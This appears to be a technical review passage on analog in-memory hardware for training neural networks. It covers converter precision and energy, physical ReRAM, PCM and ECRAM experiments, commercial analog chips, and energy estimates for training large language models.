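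Digital processors are at least well suited to computing the weight gradient. They can combine the gradient terms of a whole batch into one large matrix product, which keeps their multipliers busy and needs few memory accesses per operation. The buffer and AdamW's running averages take up more memory than the weights, but the processor reads and writes them only once per batch. In the transformer simulations a batch had 491,520 tokens, so this traffic is small compared with the arithmetic. Fully digital training with AdamW also has to store the running averages.

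### Cheaper gradients and fewer writes

The threefold limit assumes that computing the gradient takes as much energy as it does in digital training, but it can take much less. Nandakumar and colleagues designed digital and analog circuits for their MNIST network in a 14-nanometer process. They rounded the inputs and errors to 3 bits before multiplying them, but kept the buffer at 32 bits. Fewer than 1% of the resulting changes were nonzero, so the circuit could leave most of the buffer untouched. This reduced the energy of the update by a factor of 139 compared with a 32-bit digital design.

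| Design | Forward and backward | Update | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 32 bits | 5,710 nJ | 8,640 nJ | 14,350 nJ |
| Digital, 4-bit weights and 3-bit gradients | 1,796 nJ | 76 nJ | 1,870 nJ |
| Crossbars with 3-bit gradients | 21 nJ | 62 nJ | 83 nJ |

The analog design uses 172 times less energy than the 32-bit one, but much of that saving comes from a way of computing the gradient that takes less energy, which a digital chip can use too. The second row is the fairer comparison and gives a factor of 22. Since the gradient accounts for only 4% of the energy in that digital design, crossbars that used no energy at all could have saved a factor of about 25. In the analog design, the update takes three quarters of the energy and well over half of the time, so further improvements to the crossbars would achieve little.

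3-bit gradients probably would not work as well for language models. Once a network recognizes most handwritten digits, its errors on most images are close to zero, and rounding them away does little harm. A language model's errors on individual words stay large throughout training, and the useful part of the gradient is what remains after they nearly cancel. A precise sum does not help if rounding has already distorted each term in the same direction. Neither study tested such coarse gradients on a transformer.

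Less device wear is the strongest practical argument for the digital scheme. In the 3-bit design, the whole array received on average only one pulse for every two images. Over 30 passes through MNIST, that would mean 900,000 pulses spread over 397,520 devices, or about two each. AGAD's busiest gradient device could receive 7 million in a run of the same length. Digital-gradient training therefore requires very little device endurance and does not need a second, more durable kind of device for the gradients.

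## How precise must the analog-digital converters be?

In simulated training of small transformers, converters with 8 or 9 bits perform about as well as more precise ones, within the limits of what the tests can detect, if each converter's range fits its signals. A badly chosen range does more harm than losing one or two bits. Above roughly 10 bits, each extra bit multiplies a converter's energy use by about four. The 16-bit DACs in the largest language-model simulations could therefore use almost no energy or cancel the entire energy saving, depending on how engineers build them.

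### Rounding against clipping

A converter with $b$ bits has about $2^b$ levels to spread over its range. A narrower range puts the levels closer together, which reduces the small rounding error in every value, but it also clips more values at the ends. Clipping affects few values but can change them a lot.

Large arrays make this choice harder because their outputs can take so many values. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers needs 15 bits including the sign, and adding up 4,096 such products can lengthen the result by 12 bits, to 27. Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues (2019) count the bits of an exact result this way in *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference*. A 9-bit ADC that covers the full range keeps the top 9 bits and drops the other 18.

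Most sums come nowhere near the ends of that range, because positive and negative products largely cancel. If each of the 4,096 products has a typical size of 1 and a random sign, the sum could in theory reach 4,096, but its standard deviation is only 64. The table shows what a 9-bit ADC does to such outputs if they follow a bell curve and the array has 4,096 of them:

| ADC range | Rounding error, relative to a typical output | Reads with at least one clipped output |
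|---|---|---|
| −192 to 192 | 0.34% | nearly all |
| −256 to 256 | 0.45% | 23% |
| −320 to 320 | 0.56% | 0.2% |
| −384 to 384 | 0.68% | under 0.001% |
| −4,096 to 4,096 | 7.2% | none |

A converter range of five or six standard deviations of the sums almost never clips and still keeps the rounding steps small. Covering every possible sum would waste nearly four of the nine bits.

The spread of the outputs grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so four times as many inputs need twice the range, which takes one more bit if the spacing between levels stays the same. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (Andrulis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares four designs that follow this pattern. The designs add up 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 values and read the sums with 6, 7, 8 and 9 bits, respectively.

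Inference chips can sometimes use converters with fewer bits. Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, simulated an SRAM array that adds 256 products of ones and zeros. Their method for choosing the clipping points needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and cut the squared error to a quarter. It aligns the ADC's output levels with the whole numbers that such a sum can take, so rounding removes some of the noise. During training, a conductance can stop anywhere in its range, so the sums are not limited to a fixed set of values, and the 3-bit saving probably does not carry over.

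### Scaling the inputs and repeating clipped reads

Signals change size during training, so no fixed range fits them for long. The usual answer is to divide a vector by its largest value, which Gokmen and colleagues call noise management, and to repeat clipped products with halved inputs, which they call bound management. These two methods got the convolutional network to train successfully in the 2017 simulations.

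Dividing a vector by its largest entry keeps the DAC from rounding small vectors to zero. A 7-bit DAC with a range from −1 to 1 has levels about 0.016 apart. If the largest entry of a vector is 0.005, every entry rounds to zero, so the product is zero. After division by 0.005, the largest entry is 1 and an entry of 0.001 becomes 0.2, which the DAC reproduces to within 0.008. Digital circuits then multiply the product by 0.005 to undo the division.

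Wu and colleagues prove that, as the number of bits grows, this rule becomes as accurate as the best rule in a broad family that sets the range from the size of the vector. On random vectors with 48 entries, its error was within 10% of the best with 4 or more bits. At 6 bits, this held for vectors of up to 1,024 entries. With about 2,048 entries or more, the rule fell behind, especially when outliers were common, because one large entry widens the range and leaves only a few levels for the others. The test used independent random entries, and the rule may well do worse on real activations.

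An eight-layer transformer with 9-bit converters reached a loss of 2.13 when vectors were scaled by their typical size and whatever exceeded a fixed limit was clipped. The usual scaling, by the largest entry, gave 1.89. Going from 7 to 9 bits had lowered the loss by less than 0.02, so finer resolution could not make up for the clipping.

The ADC needs bound management because the size of an output is unknown until the array has computed it. An output of five times the limit takes three halvings, so the array does four reads instead of one. Each repeat takes 80 nanoseconds and 0.16 microjoules on the 2016 tile, the same as the original product with all its conversions. If 23% of the reads had to run twice, as with the second range in the table, the products would take 23% more time and energy on average.

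Repeats also reduce precision. After a halving, the digital circuits double the results, which doubles the ADC's rounding error and the read noise. The largest outputs are still fairly accurate, but small outputs in the same vector become less accurate.

A sensible ADC range makes repeats rare. Wu and colleagues set the range in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, with a generous margin. When they replayed a small trained model, they saw no repeats in the forward products, and disabling repeats left the loss essentially unchanged. They advise against removing repeats from larger models without a similar check.

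Scaling a vector of 4,096 entries takes about 12,000 digital operations to find the maximum, divide the inputs and multiply the outputs. The product involves 33.6 million operations, and Gokmen and colleagues expect scaling to add only a slight overhead. But at the 32-bit efficiency of a Rubin site, the scaling operations would use about 0.24 microjoules, more than the product itself. To reduce this energy use, the chip would have to do them in a shorter number format or scale by powers of two, which only shifts the bits.

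### Why errors are harder to convert than activations

A layer with tanh neurons produces activations between −1 and 1, which suit a DAC with a fixed range. Backpropagated errors have no natural range. They shrink during training and can differ greatly in size from one example to the next.

In language models, unscaled errors can round to zero even at much higher precision than the previous section's FP8. With the scaling runs' batches of 491,520 tokens, the error at any single output is at most about 0.000002. A 16-bit DAC with a range from −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.00003, so it would round these errors to zero unless they were scaled up first.

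Clipping is also more of a problem in the backward product than in the forward product. A tanh neuron outputs almost exactly 1 whether its input is 12 or 20, so an ADC that clips at 12 does no harm in the forward product. The results of the backward product don't pass through a function that flattens large values, so whatever the ADC cuts off is missing from the updates in the layers below.

The final layer is an exception among the forward products, because the size of its outputs determines both the prediction and the error that starts the backward pass. Rekhi and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with simulated analog errors in the forward pass only. The network stopped learning when the last layer included these analog errors, so they left them out of that layer during training.

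### How many bits a small transformer needs

Wu and colleagues varied the precision of the converters in a two-layer transformer trained to predict characters in Shakespeare. They tried every combination of 4 to 9 bits in the forward and backward products, first for the ADCs and then for the DACs. Digital training of a model this size gave a loss of 2.23.

| Converter varied | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
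|---|---|---|
| ADC, with 7-bit DACs | 2.33 (8 bits forward, 8 backward) | 3.53 (4 forward, 4 backward) |
| DAC, with 9-bit ADCs | 2.27 (8 forward, 9 backward) | 2.53 (5 forward, 4 backward) |

A loss of 2.33 is equivalent to choosing among about 10 equally likely characters, and 3.53 to choosing among 34. The worst results all came from 4-bit ADCs in the forward product. Both directions used scaling, which removes most of the extra difficulty of converting errors in the backward product. The remaining rounding probably hurts the forward product more because it distorts the predictions, while rounding in the backward product only disturbs weight changes, and these disturbances partly average out.

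DAC precision mattered much less than ADC precision. Each output is a sum over many inputs, so the DACs' rounding errors on those inputs tend to cancel. The ADC rounds the finished sum, so its error has no chance to cancel within that sum.

The simulated read noise may explain why the ninth ADC bit brought no visible gain. AIHWKit's default ADC range is −12 to 12, with read noise of 0.06. Over this range, the typical rounding error is 0.014 at 9 bits, 0.055 at 7 bits and 0.5 at 4 bits. Rounding error and read noise are therefore about equal at 7 bits, and any further bits mostly resolve noise. At 4 bits, the rounding error is about half the size of a typical output in a layer with 48 inputs, at least early in training.

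The eight-layer test with perfect converters, mentioned in the previous section, was one of four at different depths. Wu and colleagues label this control S-PIO, for perfect input and output, and it keeps the simulated devices and their imperfect updates:

| Layers | Digital training | Perfect input and output | Ordinary converters and read noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.228 | 2.221 | 2.346 |
| 4 | 2.024 | 2.021 | 2.090 |
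| 6 | 1.901 | 1.920 | 1.968 |
| 8 | 1.842 | 1.848 | 1.891 |

Perfect input and output closed the gap to digital training in the two smaller models and most of it in the two larger ones. This control removes read noise as well as converter error, so it does not show that better converters alone would do the same. By the estimate above, the read noise is about four times as large as the rounding error of a 9-bit ADC, so reducing it might help more than adding bits. However, the best loss in the DAC series was 0.05 lower than the best with 7-bit DACs, so an eighth or ninth DAC bit may have some value.

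These are all single runs, and nearly identical setups in the same paper differ by up to 0.016. The models are also very narrow, with 48 values per character. Wider layers need a wider ADC range but not necessarily more bits, because the spread of their outputs grows in the same proportion. Outliers could change that, and they become more likely as vectors get longer.

### What each bit costs

Thermal noise makes high precision energy-intensive. A converter holds its signal as a voltage on a capacitor, and random motion of the charges disturbs this voltage by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the capacitance. Adding one bit of precision requires halving the noise, and therefore four times the capacitance, which takes four times the energy to charge. According to lecture slides by Khanna (2019), power instead grows eightfold per bit when mismatch between components is the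 limit, and twofold when the limit is the circuit's basic switching energy.

For existing converters, Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, fits published measurements with

$$E = 100\ \text{fJ}\times b + 1\ \text{aJ}\times 4^b,$$

where $b$ is the effective number of bits (an attojoule, aJ, is a thousandth of a femtojoule). The fit is deliberately conservative. Rekhi and colleagues instead draw a lower bound through the best converters in Murmann's survey, at 0.3 picojoules up to 10.5 bits and four times more for each bit after that.

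| Effective bits | Murmann's fit | One more bit multiplies it by | Lower bound of Rekhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 pJ | 1.3 | 0.3 pJ |
| 6 | 0.6 pJ | 1.2 | 0.3 pJ |
| 8 | 0.9 pJ | 1.3 | 0.3 pJ |
| 9 | 1.2 pJ | 1.8 | 0.3 pJ |
| 10 | 2.0 pJ | 2.6 | 0.3 pJ |
| 12 | 18 pJ | 3.8 | 2.5 pJ |
| 14 | 270 pJ | 4.0 | 40 pJ |
| 16 | 4,300 pJ | 4.0 | 640 pJ |

The fourfold rule thus applies only to precise converters. Cutting an ADC from 8 bits to 6 saves about 30% of its energy, which is not worthwhile if the model then needs more training to reach the same loss.

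Converters in real arrays can use more energy than the fit predicts. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst, 2023) uses the same formula and found three chips whose ADCs took about four times the predicted energy. It also notes that newer manufacturing processes make digital designs much more energy efficient but hardly improve analog ones. ADCs took half the total energy in the 2016 tile, and Kavishwar and Shanbhag report that they still take up to 60% in current analog chips.

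Area is less sensitive to precision. Andrulis and colleagues fit the area of an ADC, in square micrometers, as

$$21.1 \times (\text{process in nm}) \times (\text{conversions per second})^{0.2} \times (\text{energy per conversion in pJ})^{0.3}.$$

A fourfold increase in energy therefore adds only about 50% to the area. In a 32-nanometer process, a 9-bit ADC shared by 64 columns of the 2016 tile would occupy roughly 0.04 square millimeters. The 64 ADCs together would occupy about 2.7 square millimeters, as much as the arrays.

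Murmann's analysis also shows a limit to how much energy larger arrays can save by sharing an ADC across more multiplications. In the circuits Murmann studied, the array averages charges on capacitors, so the signal gets smaller as the array grows. Quadrupling the rows halves the signal. Once noise is the limit, reading the halved signal takes four times the energy, so the energy per multiplication stops falling. With 1,152 rows, the ADC needs about 5 bits more than the inputs have. Murmann concludes that it is hard for analog circuits to compete with digital ones above 6 or 7 bits. Resistive crossbars add currents instead of averaging charges, so they avoid this loss of signal, though their amplifiers also use energy.

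Rekhi and colleagues are also cautious about high-precision analog computing. They estimate that keeping ResNet-50 within 0.4 percentage points of its digital accuracy takes at least about 300 femtojoules per multiply-add. This is 6.7 TOPS/W, about the same as a Rubin site at FP8. However, their ADCs cover the full range of possible sums, so some of that energy goes to precision that isn't used.

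### The price of the converters in the scaling runs

Using 9-bit ADCs, as in the scaling runs, changes the estimated saving little, because the 2016 tile's energy budget already includes them at about 19 picojoules per conversion. If each conversion instead took 1.2 picojoules, as in Murmann's fit, the tile's efficiency would rise from 210 to about 400 TOPS/W. With digital gradients, this would raise the saving in linear layers only from 2.8-fold to 2.9-fold.

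The 16-bit DACs are the real uncertainty. The 2016 tile has only 5-bit inputs, and there is no standard price for 16-bit ones. Houshmand and colleagues found that DACs in analog SRAM chips use about 44 femtojoules per bit, but those chips have much coarser inputs, and a formula that ignores thermal noise is hard to trust at 16 bits. The table adds various DACs to the 2016 tile, one per input, and compares the result with Rubin at FP8:

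| Inputs | Energy per product | TOPS/W | Saving with digital gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits, as in 2016 | 0.16 µJ | 210 | 2.8× |
| 8 bits, at the price of an 8-bit ADC | 0.16 µJ | 205 | 2.8× |
| 16 bits, at 44 fJ per bit | 0.16 µJ | 206 | 2.8× |
| 16 bits, sent one at a time in 16 reads | 2.6 µJ | 13 | 1.5× |
| 16 bits, at the lower bound for a 16-bit ADC | 2.8 µJ | 12 | 1.4× |
| 16 bits, at Murmann's price for a 16-bit ADC | 17.8 µJ | 1.9 | 0.4× |

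In the last row, training would use almost three times as much energy as on digital hardware. A true 16-bit DAC probably falls between the extremes, but even in the middle rows about half of the saving disappears.

The DACs almost certainly need fewer than 16 bits. With the ADC range used in the scaling runs, a 7-bit DAC adds about two thirds as much rounding error to an output as the 9-bit ADC does, whatever the width of the layer. A 16-bit DAC would reduce the DAC's error by a factor of about 500, but the ADC's error would remain. An 8- or 9-bit DAC would keep nearly all of the 2.8-fold saving, and it was precise enough in the two-layer transformer. Wu and colleagues leave lower converter precision in the larger models to future work.

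## What has been trained on physical devices?

The largest networks trained with their weights stored on physical devices had about 200,000 weights, about 1/600 as many as the largest simulated network. An ordinary computer calculated their matrix products, the operations that crossbars are meant to make more efficient. Networks that used physical arrays for these calculations were smaller, and most had fewer than 10,000 weights.

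### Counting the experiments

Wu and colleagues published a table of analog training studies alongside their transformer simulations. The table separates physical experiments from simulated ones, and 11 of its 34 entries are physical. The largest physical network has about 205,000 weights, and the largest simulated one has 123.5 million.

An experiment counts as physical if the learning task ran with real devices, even if a computer or laboratory instruments calculated the gradients, routed the signals and controlled the pulses. Measuring some devices and then simulating a network built from them does not qualify. The table is limited to physical experiments with all of the network's matrix and convolution weights on analog arrays. This excludes experiments like the multi-tile training of ResNet-34, where the early layers stayed digital. Each weight counts once, however many devices store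 it, and weights that stay fixed during the experiment count too.

The largest physical entry appears to break the second rule. Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM (2018) classified CIFAR-100 images with 204,900 weights. That is 2,049 × 100, the size of a single layer connecting 2,048 image features and one constant input to 100 categories. The features came from a network pretrained digitally on other photographs. Wu and colleagues excluded another experiment, with up to 256,000 trained weights, because its feature extractor was frozen. If the rule applies to both, the largest entry is the MNIST network of Nandakumar and colleagues, with 198,760 weights. The gap between experiment and simulation is then a factor of 620, almost the same as before.

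The difference in training data is larger. To compare images with text, Wu and colleagues cut each image into patches and count each patch as a token, so the 60,000 MNIST images come to 240,000 tokens. Their largest simulation processed 2.4 billion tokens, 10,000 times as many. They describe the conversion as a rough measure of scale, but even a tenfold error would still leave a large difference.

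The table's most important omission is a ReRAM chip from Tsinghua University, which Zhang and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023. It matters because its learning circuits are on the same chip as the arrays, whereas Wu and colleagues conclude that physical experiments commonly depend on external control. The chip adapts networks to new conditions in tasks such as motion control and speech recognition. To keep the circuits simple, it computes the direction of each weight change but not its exact size. It has roughly 160,000 devices, two per weight, which would not be a record. The table also omits the small hardware test of Tiki-Taka version 2, which used six transistors for every ReRAM device, according to Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025) in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*.

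### What the devices did and what the computer did

Four of the listed experiments divided the work in different ways. Burr and colleagues (2015), Ambrogio and colleagues, and Nandakumar and colleagues used PCM, while Yao and colleagues (2020) used ReRAM.

| Experiment | Weights | Physical part | Done by a computer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr and colleagues | 165,000 | PCM pairs | matrix products, choice of pulses | 83%, MNIST |
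| Ambrogio and colleagues | 205,000 | PCM pairs | matrix products, simulation of the capacitors | about 68%, CIFAR-100 |
| Nandakumar and colleagues | 199,000 | PCM pairs | matrix products, gradients, buffer | 97.7%, MNIST |
| Yao and colleagues | 2,800 | ReRAM pairs, including their matrix products | initial training, later weight changes | over 96%, MNIST |

**Burr and colleagues** showed early on how badly real devices can disturb training. They trained a network on 5,000 MNIST images, changing its weights with pulses that each raised the conductance of one device in a pair. PCM conductance rises by uneven amounts and then saturates, so the pulses often made the wrong change. The network reached 83% accuracy, far below the 97.7% that Nandakumar and colleagues reached five years later, although part of that difference comes from the smaller training set. Burr and colleagues also built a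 simulator that matched their experiment and used it to find which imperfections did the most harm. Much of the later work on device requirements follows the same approach.

**Ambrogio and colleagues** stored each weight in a pair of phase-change memory (PCM) devices and a capacitor, whose charge can rise and fall in nearly equal steps. Training changed the capacitor's charge, and the system periodically moved the accumulated value to the PCM, where it would not leak away. This avoided writing every small change to the PCM. The PCM devices were real, but the capacitors and their transistors were simulated, with expected manufacturing variations included.

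Those variations would have biased the updates. To cancel the bias, Ambrogio and colleagues reversed the sign of the capacitor's contribution to the weight after each transfer, and reversed the updates to match. If unequal upward and downward steps add an unwanted 0.02 to the capacitor between two transfers, the next unwanted 0.02 counts as −0.02 and cancels the first, while the useful changes still add up. The sign flips in chopped Tiki-Taka work on the same principle. With this method, the network was as accurate as one trained in software on both MNIST and CIFAR-100.

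In all three PCM experiments, a computer calculated the products digitally from the conductances, so none fully qualifies as analog in-memory training. The experiments are good evidence about writing and storing weights, because the noise, drift and defects were real. But calculating the products digitally avoids the voltage losses along the wires, the noise of reading thousands of devices at once, and the rounding and clipping in the ADCs. The experiments also provide no evidence about speed or energy, because reading out all the weights to a computer requires the data movement that a crossbar is supposed to avoid.

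**Yao and colleagues** computed the products on eight physical ReRAM arrays of 2,048 devices each, which together held a five-layer convolutional network. They trained the network in software and then wrote the weights to the devices. Errors in writing the weights lowered the accuracy, so they retrained only the last layer on the hardware to compensate for errors in the earlier layers. Repairing a digitally trained network is easier than training from scratch because it needs far fewer updates and the convolutional layers never have to learn from error signals that passed through noisy analog products. Wu and colleagues nevertheless list the experiment as training from scratch.

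Other groups did train small networks from scratch on ReRAM arrays, with a computer calculating the weight changes. The largest of these networks in the table have 8,200 weights. One of them, trained by Yi and colleagues (2023), learned to recognize Braille words without ordinary backpropagation. The network settles into one state with only the input applied and into another when its outputs are also pushed toward the correct answer, and the difference between the two states determines the weight changes. This method needs no separate backward product, but the network must settle twice per example.

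There is even less physical evidence for ECRAM, the device family that does best in simulation. The table has two ECRAM experiments. One, from 2021, used nine weights to learn the truth tables of logic gates, with parallel updates in the array. Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier with 60 weights on a dataset of mushrooms. They could send pulses to the devices without checking afterward because the devices' response was nearly linear and symmetric. Software handled the activations, the routing of signals and the gradients. They also simulated an image classifier with 13 million weights, over 200,000 times as many as they had trained physically.

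The newer ECRAM arrays have not closed this gap. Tasnim and colleagues only simulated the network meant to learn on their array. Kwak and Kim's array, with one device per weight, could hold about a fiftieth of the weights in the 2020 PCM network.

### Devices meant for both training and inference

A device that works well for training may be poor at retaining the trained weights. Two studies from 2025 address this problem. Falcone and colleagues at IBM tried to meet both needs with one type of ReRAM, while Martemucci and colleagues combined two types of memory.

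Falcone and colleagues added a conductive metal-oxide layer on top of the usual hafnium oxide. An initial voltage of about 3.2 volts forms a filament in the hafnium oxide, as in ordinary ReRAM. In their model, the filament then keeps its width, and further pulses move oxygen vacancies within the layer above it. This makes switching more gradual than repeatedly breaking and rebuilding a filament. All 32 devices in their 8 × 4 array formed successfully and switched at 1.5 volts or less, with only one transistor per device.

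For inference, the circuit wrote each conductance with repeated pulses and checks. It took about 11 pulses per device to come within 2% of the target and about 89 to come within 0.2%. The array could hold 35 clearly separate levels. In simulated matrix products on a 64 × 64 array, the error was a tenth of earlier technology's one second after writing and a third of it after ten years.

To study training, Falcone and colleagues applied identical pulses without checking the result of each one, and measured how the conductances responded. They put the measured asymmetry, nonlinearity and variation into a device model and simulated training a fully connected and a recurrent network, using AGAD to correct for errors in the reference. The simulated networks came close to software accuracy on several datasets, but the team did not train a network on the 32 devices themselves.

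All 32 devices worked, which is encouraging. A device model based on 32 samples can describe typical behavior well, but it can't reliably predict rare failures. If 1% of devices were defective, an array of 32 would still have no defects about 72% of the time. The same defect rate would affect about 2,350 of the 235,000 weights in the simulated fully connected network. The ReRAM arrays modeled in AIHWKit had far higher defect rates.

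Martemucci and colleagues stored two copies of each weight. Ferroelectric capacitors, which keep a bit in the direction of a material's electric polarization, hold a precise 10-bit copy that changes often during training. Pairs of memristors (another name for resistive memory devices) hold a coarser copy that the network uses to compute its products. This division suits the devices because ferroelectric capacitors survive many writes but lose their content when read, while memristors can be read repeatedly but wear out when written.

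At intervals, the circuit copies the sign and the three most significant bits of each precise weight to its memristor pair. If the other nine bits give the size of the weight, from 0 to 511, the coarse copy moves in steps of 64. A weight of 200 puts the memristors at level 3, which stands for 192, and they don't need to move to level 4 until training raises the precise weight to 256. Wu and colleagues note that this closely resembles the digital buffer in digital-gradient training. The precise copy is stored in on-chip ferroelectric memory instead of ordinary digital memory, but other circuits still have to compute the gradient.

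Martemucci and colleagues, too, simulated the training, based on measurements of how accurately values passed from capacitors to memristors in physical devices. The largest network that meets the table's criteria has 187,800 weights and learned to classify pictures of clothing. In larger tests on the image classifier MobileNet-V2, the feature extractor stayed fixed and only a final classifier was trained.

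### Transfer learning as a nearer use

As a compromise, several of these experiments trained only the end of a network or started from digitally trained weights. Hardware intended for this kind of training would avoid much of the difficulty of analog training. In transfer learning, a network that has already learned one task adapts to a related one. This usually takes much less data and smaller weight changes, and digital pretraining gives the network useful features.

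Ando and colleagues reported the most direct test in 2025, at the electronics conference IEDM. They used an analog training algorithm and a ReRAM array compatible with a 14-nanometer chip process. They adapted a 16-weight classifier on the hardware to tell two kinds of MNIST image apart, and a vision transformer with 9.6 million weights in simulation. The hardware test shows that the devices, circuits and algorithm can work together on a process much closer to modern chip production than that of most laboratory arrays. But errors have little chance to build up from layer to layer with 16 weights, and this buildup was the main problem when Li and colleagues moved more of ResNet-34 onto analog tiles.

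The largest transfer-learning simulation in the table is by Fagbohungbe and colleagues (2025). They pretrained an image transformer with 26.6 million weights digitally on CIFAR-10, then adapted it to two or five CIFAR-100 categories with chopped Tiki-Taka. Five categories contain only 2,500 training images, which makes wear much less of a problem. At four pulses per image, the rate of the busiest gradient devices in AGAD's convolutional network, one pass through those images takes 10,000 pulses. But separating five categories is a modest task for a network of this size, and the simulation treated weight-transfer errors as simple bell-shaped noise.

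Transfer learning could suit a device that has to adapt to its owner or surroundings on little power, as the Tsinghua chip does. But it doesn't reduce the energy used for pretraining, which is most of the energy used to train large models.

### Commercial chips

Companies that sell analog chips have so far concentrated on inference, mainly for laptops and other small devices. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, November 2026) describes the EN100, a card that fits the M.2 slots in many laptops and delivers 200 TOPS at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS/W. It uses capacitors and SRAM instead of resistive devices, so even if it succeeds, we would learn little about ReRAM or ECRAM. TetraMem's chips do use ReRAM, but they too are meant for inference.

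Inference chips are easier to build than training chips because they need no backward pass, symmetric conductance steps or devices that withstand millions of pulses. Sales of inference chips could help analog training indirectly by paying for better converters and more reliable manufacturing of resistive memory, but they give companies little reason to improve device symmetry.

### Solving equations instead of multiplying

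Anatrix, a company in China, has tested a new analog chip on training, but for a different purpose. The chip solves matrix equations such as those in second-order training, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

An example with two weights shows why this helps. Suppose the first weight is too high by 1 and the second is too low by 1, and the curvature matrix and gradient are

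$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = H\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient for the second weight is zero, so ordinary gradient descent would at first change only the first weight. A second-order method solves $Hs = g$ to get $s = (1, -1)$ and subtracts $s$ from the weights, which corrects both in one step. The loss of a real network is not a perfect parabola, so training takes many steps, but often fewer than with first-order methods. *RePAST* (2022), a design for a ReRAM training accelerator, cites a second-order optimizer as halving the number of iterations for ResNet-50.

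A resistive array can solve such an equation by running a matrix product in reverse, finding the voltages that produce known currents. The conductances hold $H$, here 2, 1, 1 and 1 microsiemens. The circuit fixes the currents at 1 and 0 microamperes, and amplifiers adjust the voltages until the array carries those currents. The voltages settle at 1 and −1 volts, which is the solution. On a digital processor, the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix size. *RePAST* describes how designers reduce this by splitting the matrix into blocks and ignoring the connections between them. Splitting it into eight equal blocks cuts the computation 64-fold, but a block size with that saving may slow convergence by 29.4%, which offsets part of the gain.

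Device errors matter more here than in multiplication. If the top-left conductance is 1.9 instead of 2, an error of 5%, the solution becomes (1.11, −1.11), an error of 11%. This error can be reduced by multiplying the result by the correct matrix, measuring how far the product is from $g$, and using the difference to solve for a correction. In this example, the error falls to 1.2% after the second solution and 0.14% after the third. Researchers at Peking University used this kind of refinement to solve 16 × 16 problems to 24-bit precision with 3-bit ReRAM chips. In its account of the work, the university projects that future improvements could make the technology 1,000 times faster than an Nvidia H100.

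Zhang, Luo and others in the Peking group applied the technique to training in December 2025. *First Demonstration of Second-order Training of Deep Neural Networks* describes how they trained a two-layer convolutional network to recognize handwritten letters. Their method needed 26% fewer passes through the data than gradient descent with momentum and 61% fewer than Adam. Those savings come from the second-order method, so a digital computer running it should get them too. For the hardware itself, they report 5.88 times the throughput and 6.9 times the energy efficiency of digital processors on a larger task.

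Anatrix is turning the group's research into a product. Its much-repeated figures for reducing the overhead of parameter updates come from a newspaper report of November 15, 2026, *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* (张, 2026). The reductions are 92% for an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) with 2.93 million parameters and 56% for a transformer with 2.72 million. The company's AX100 chip solves one matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds at about 80 milliwatts, or at most 8 nanojoules per solution.

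It is unclear what these percentages measure. The Chinese report refers to the "consumption" of training updates, which could mean energy, time or arithmetic, and Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) translates it as computing cost. Neither article names the optimizer or processor used for comparison. The Chinese report attributes the reduction to the second-order scheme, so a large part of it may come from needing fewer updates, as in the Peking experiment. Updates are also only one part of training. If they took a third of the total energy, cutting their energy by 92% or 56% would reduce the total by 31% or 19%.

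The AX100 results also do not show that a network's weights can learn on resistive devices. The array holds the equation to be solved, while the weights can stay in digital memory. (A June profile, 量子位's *让矩阵归模拟，让逻辑归数字！这家中国团队重新定义了计算机* (2026), describes Anatrix's chips as built on memory arrays, but the November reports do not specify the type of memory.) Keeping the weights in digital memory avoids asymmetric weight updates, but the curvature changes during training, so the circuit has to rewrite the array regularly, and accurate writing takes far longer than 100 nanoseconds. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) lists the overhead of reprogramming among the major challenges for in-memory computing. A solver's savings will therefore depend on how many equations it can solve before the matrix becomes outdated.

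Most language models are trained with AdamW, which doesn't solve matrix equations. Muon comes closer to doing so because it transforms each layer's averaged gradient as a whole matrix. *Physical Muon* (2026) proposes a circuit for this step that stores the matrix in an 8-bit resistor array and the result on capacitors. In a circuit simulation on a small synthetic task, the circuit's imperfections barely changed the direction of the updates. For a language model with 124 million weights, the circuit is projected to use 0.45 to 1.04 joules per training step, compared with 1.38 to 3.00 joules on digital hardware.

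A saving of one or two joules is small compared with the energy used by the rest of the step. With Wu and colleagues' batches of 491,520 tokens, the matrix products and gradients for a model of this size take about 365 trillion operations, which would use about 52 joules at Rubin's peak FP8 efficiency. The circuit would save 2 to 4% of the step's total energy. The percentage saved would be larger with smaller batches, because the optimizer runs once per batch regardless of the number of tokens.

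## Would the savings survive in the training of a large language model?

An ideal analog machine would train a large language model with about a hundredth of the electricity that current digital hardware needs. Most of that saving disappears after counting the work that has to stay digital. The saving falls to about 1.4-fold with the scheme used for the largest simulated transformers and extra training to make up for lost accuracy. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of training, so chip prices and speed affect the total more.

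### A trillion weights on the 2016 tile

Gokmen and Vlasov predicted in 2016 that clusters of their accelerators would handle problems with trillions of parameters. Their tile figures are enough to estimate the resources such a job would need, but these are only calculations, since nobody has built the hardware.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. One with 138 standard transformer layers, each 24,576 values wide, has 12 × 24,576² weights per layer and 1.0 trillion in total. The width is six times the side of a 4,096 × 4,096 tile, so each layer fills exactly 12 × 6² = 432 tiles, and the whole model fills about 60,000.

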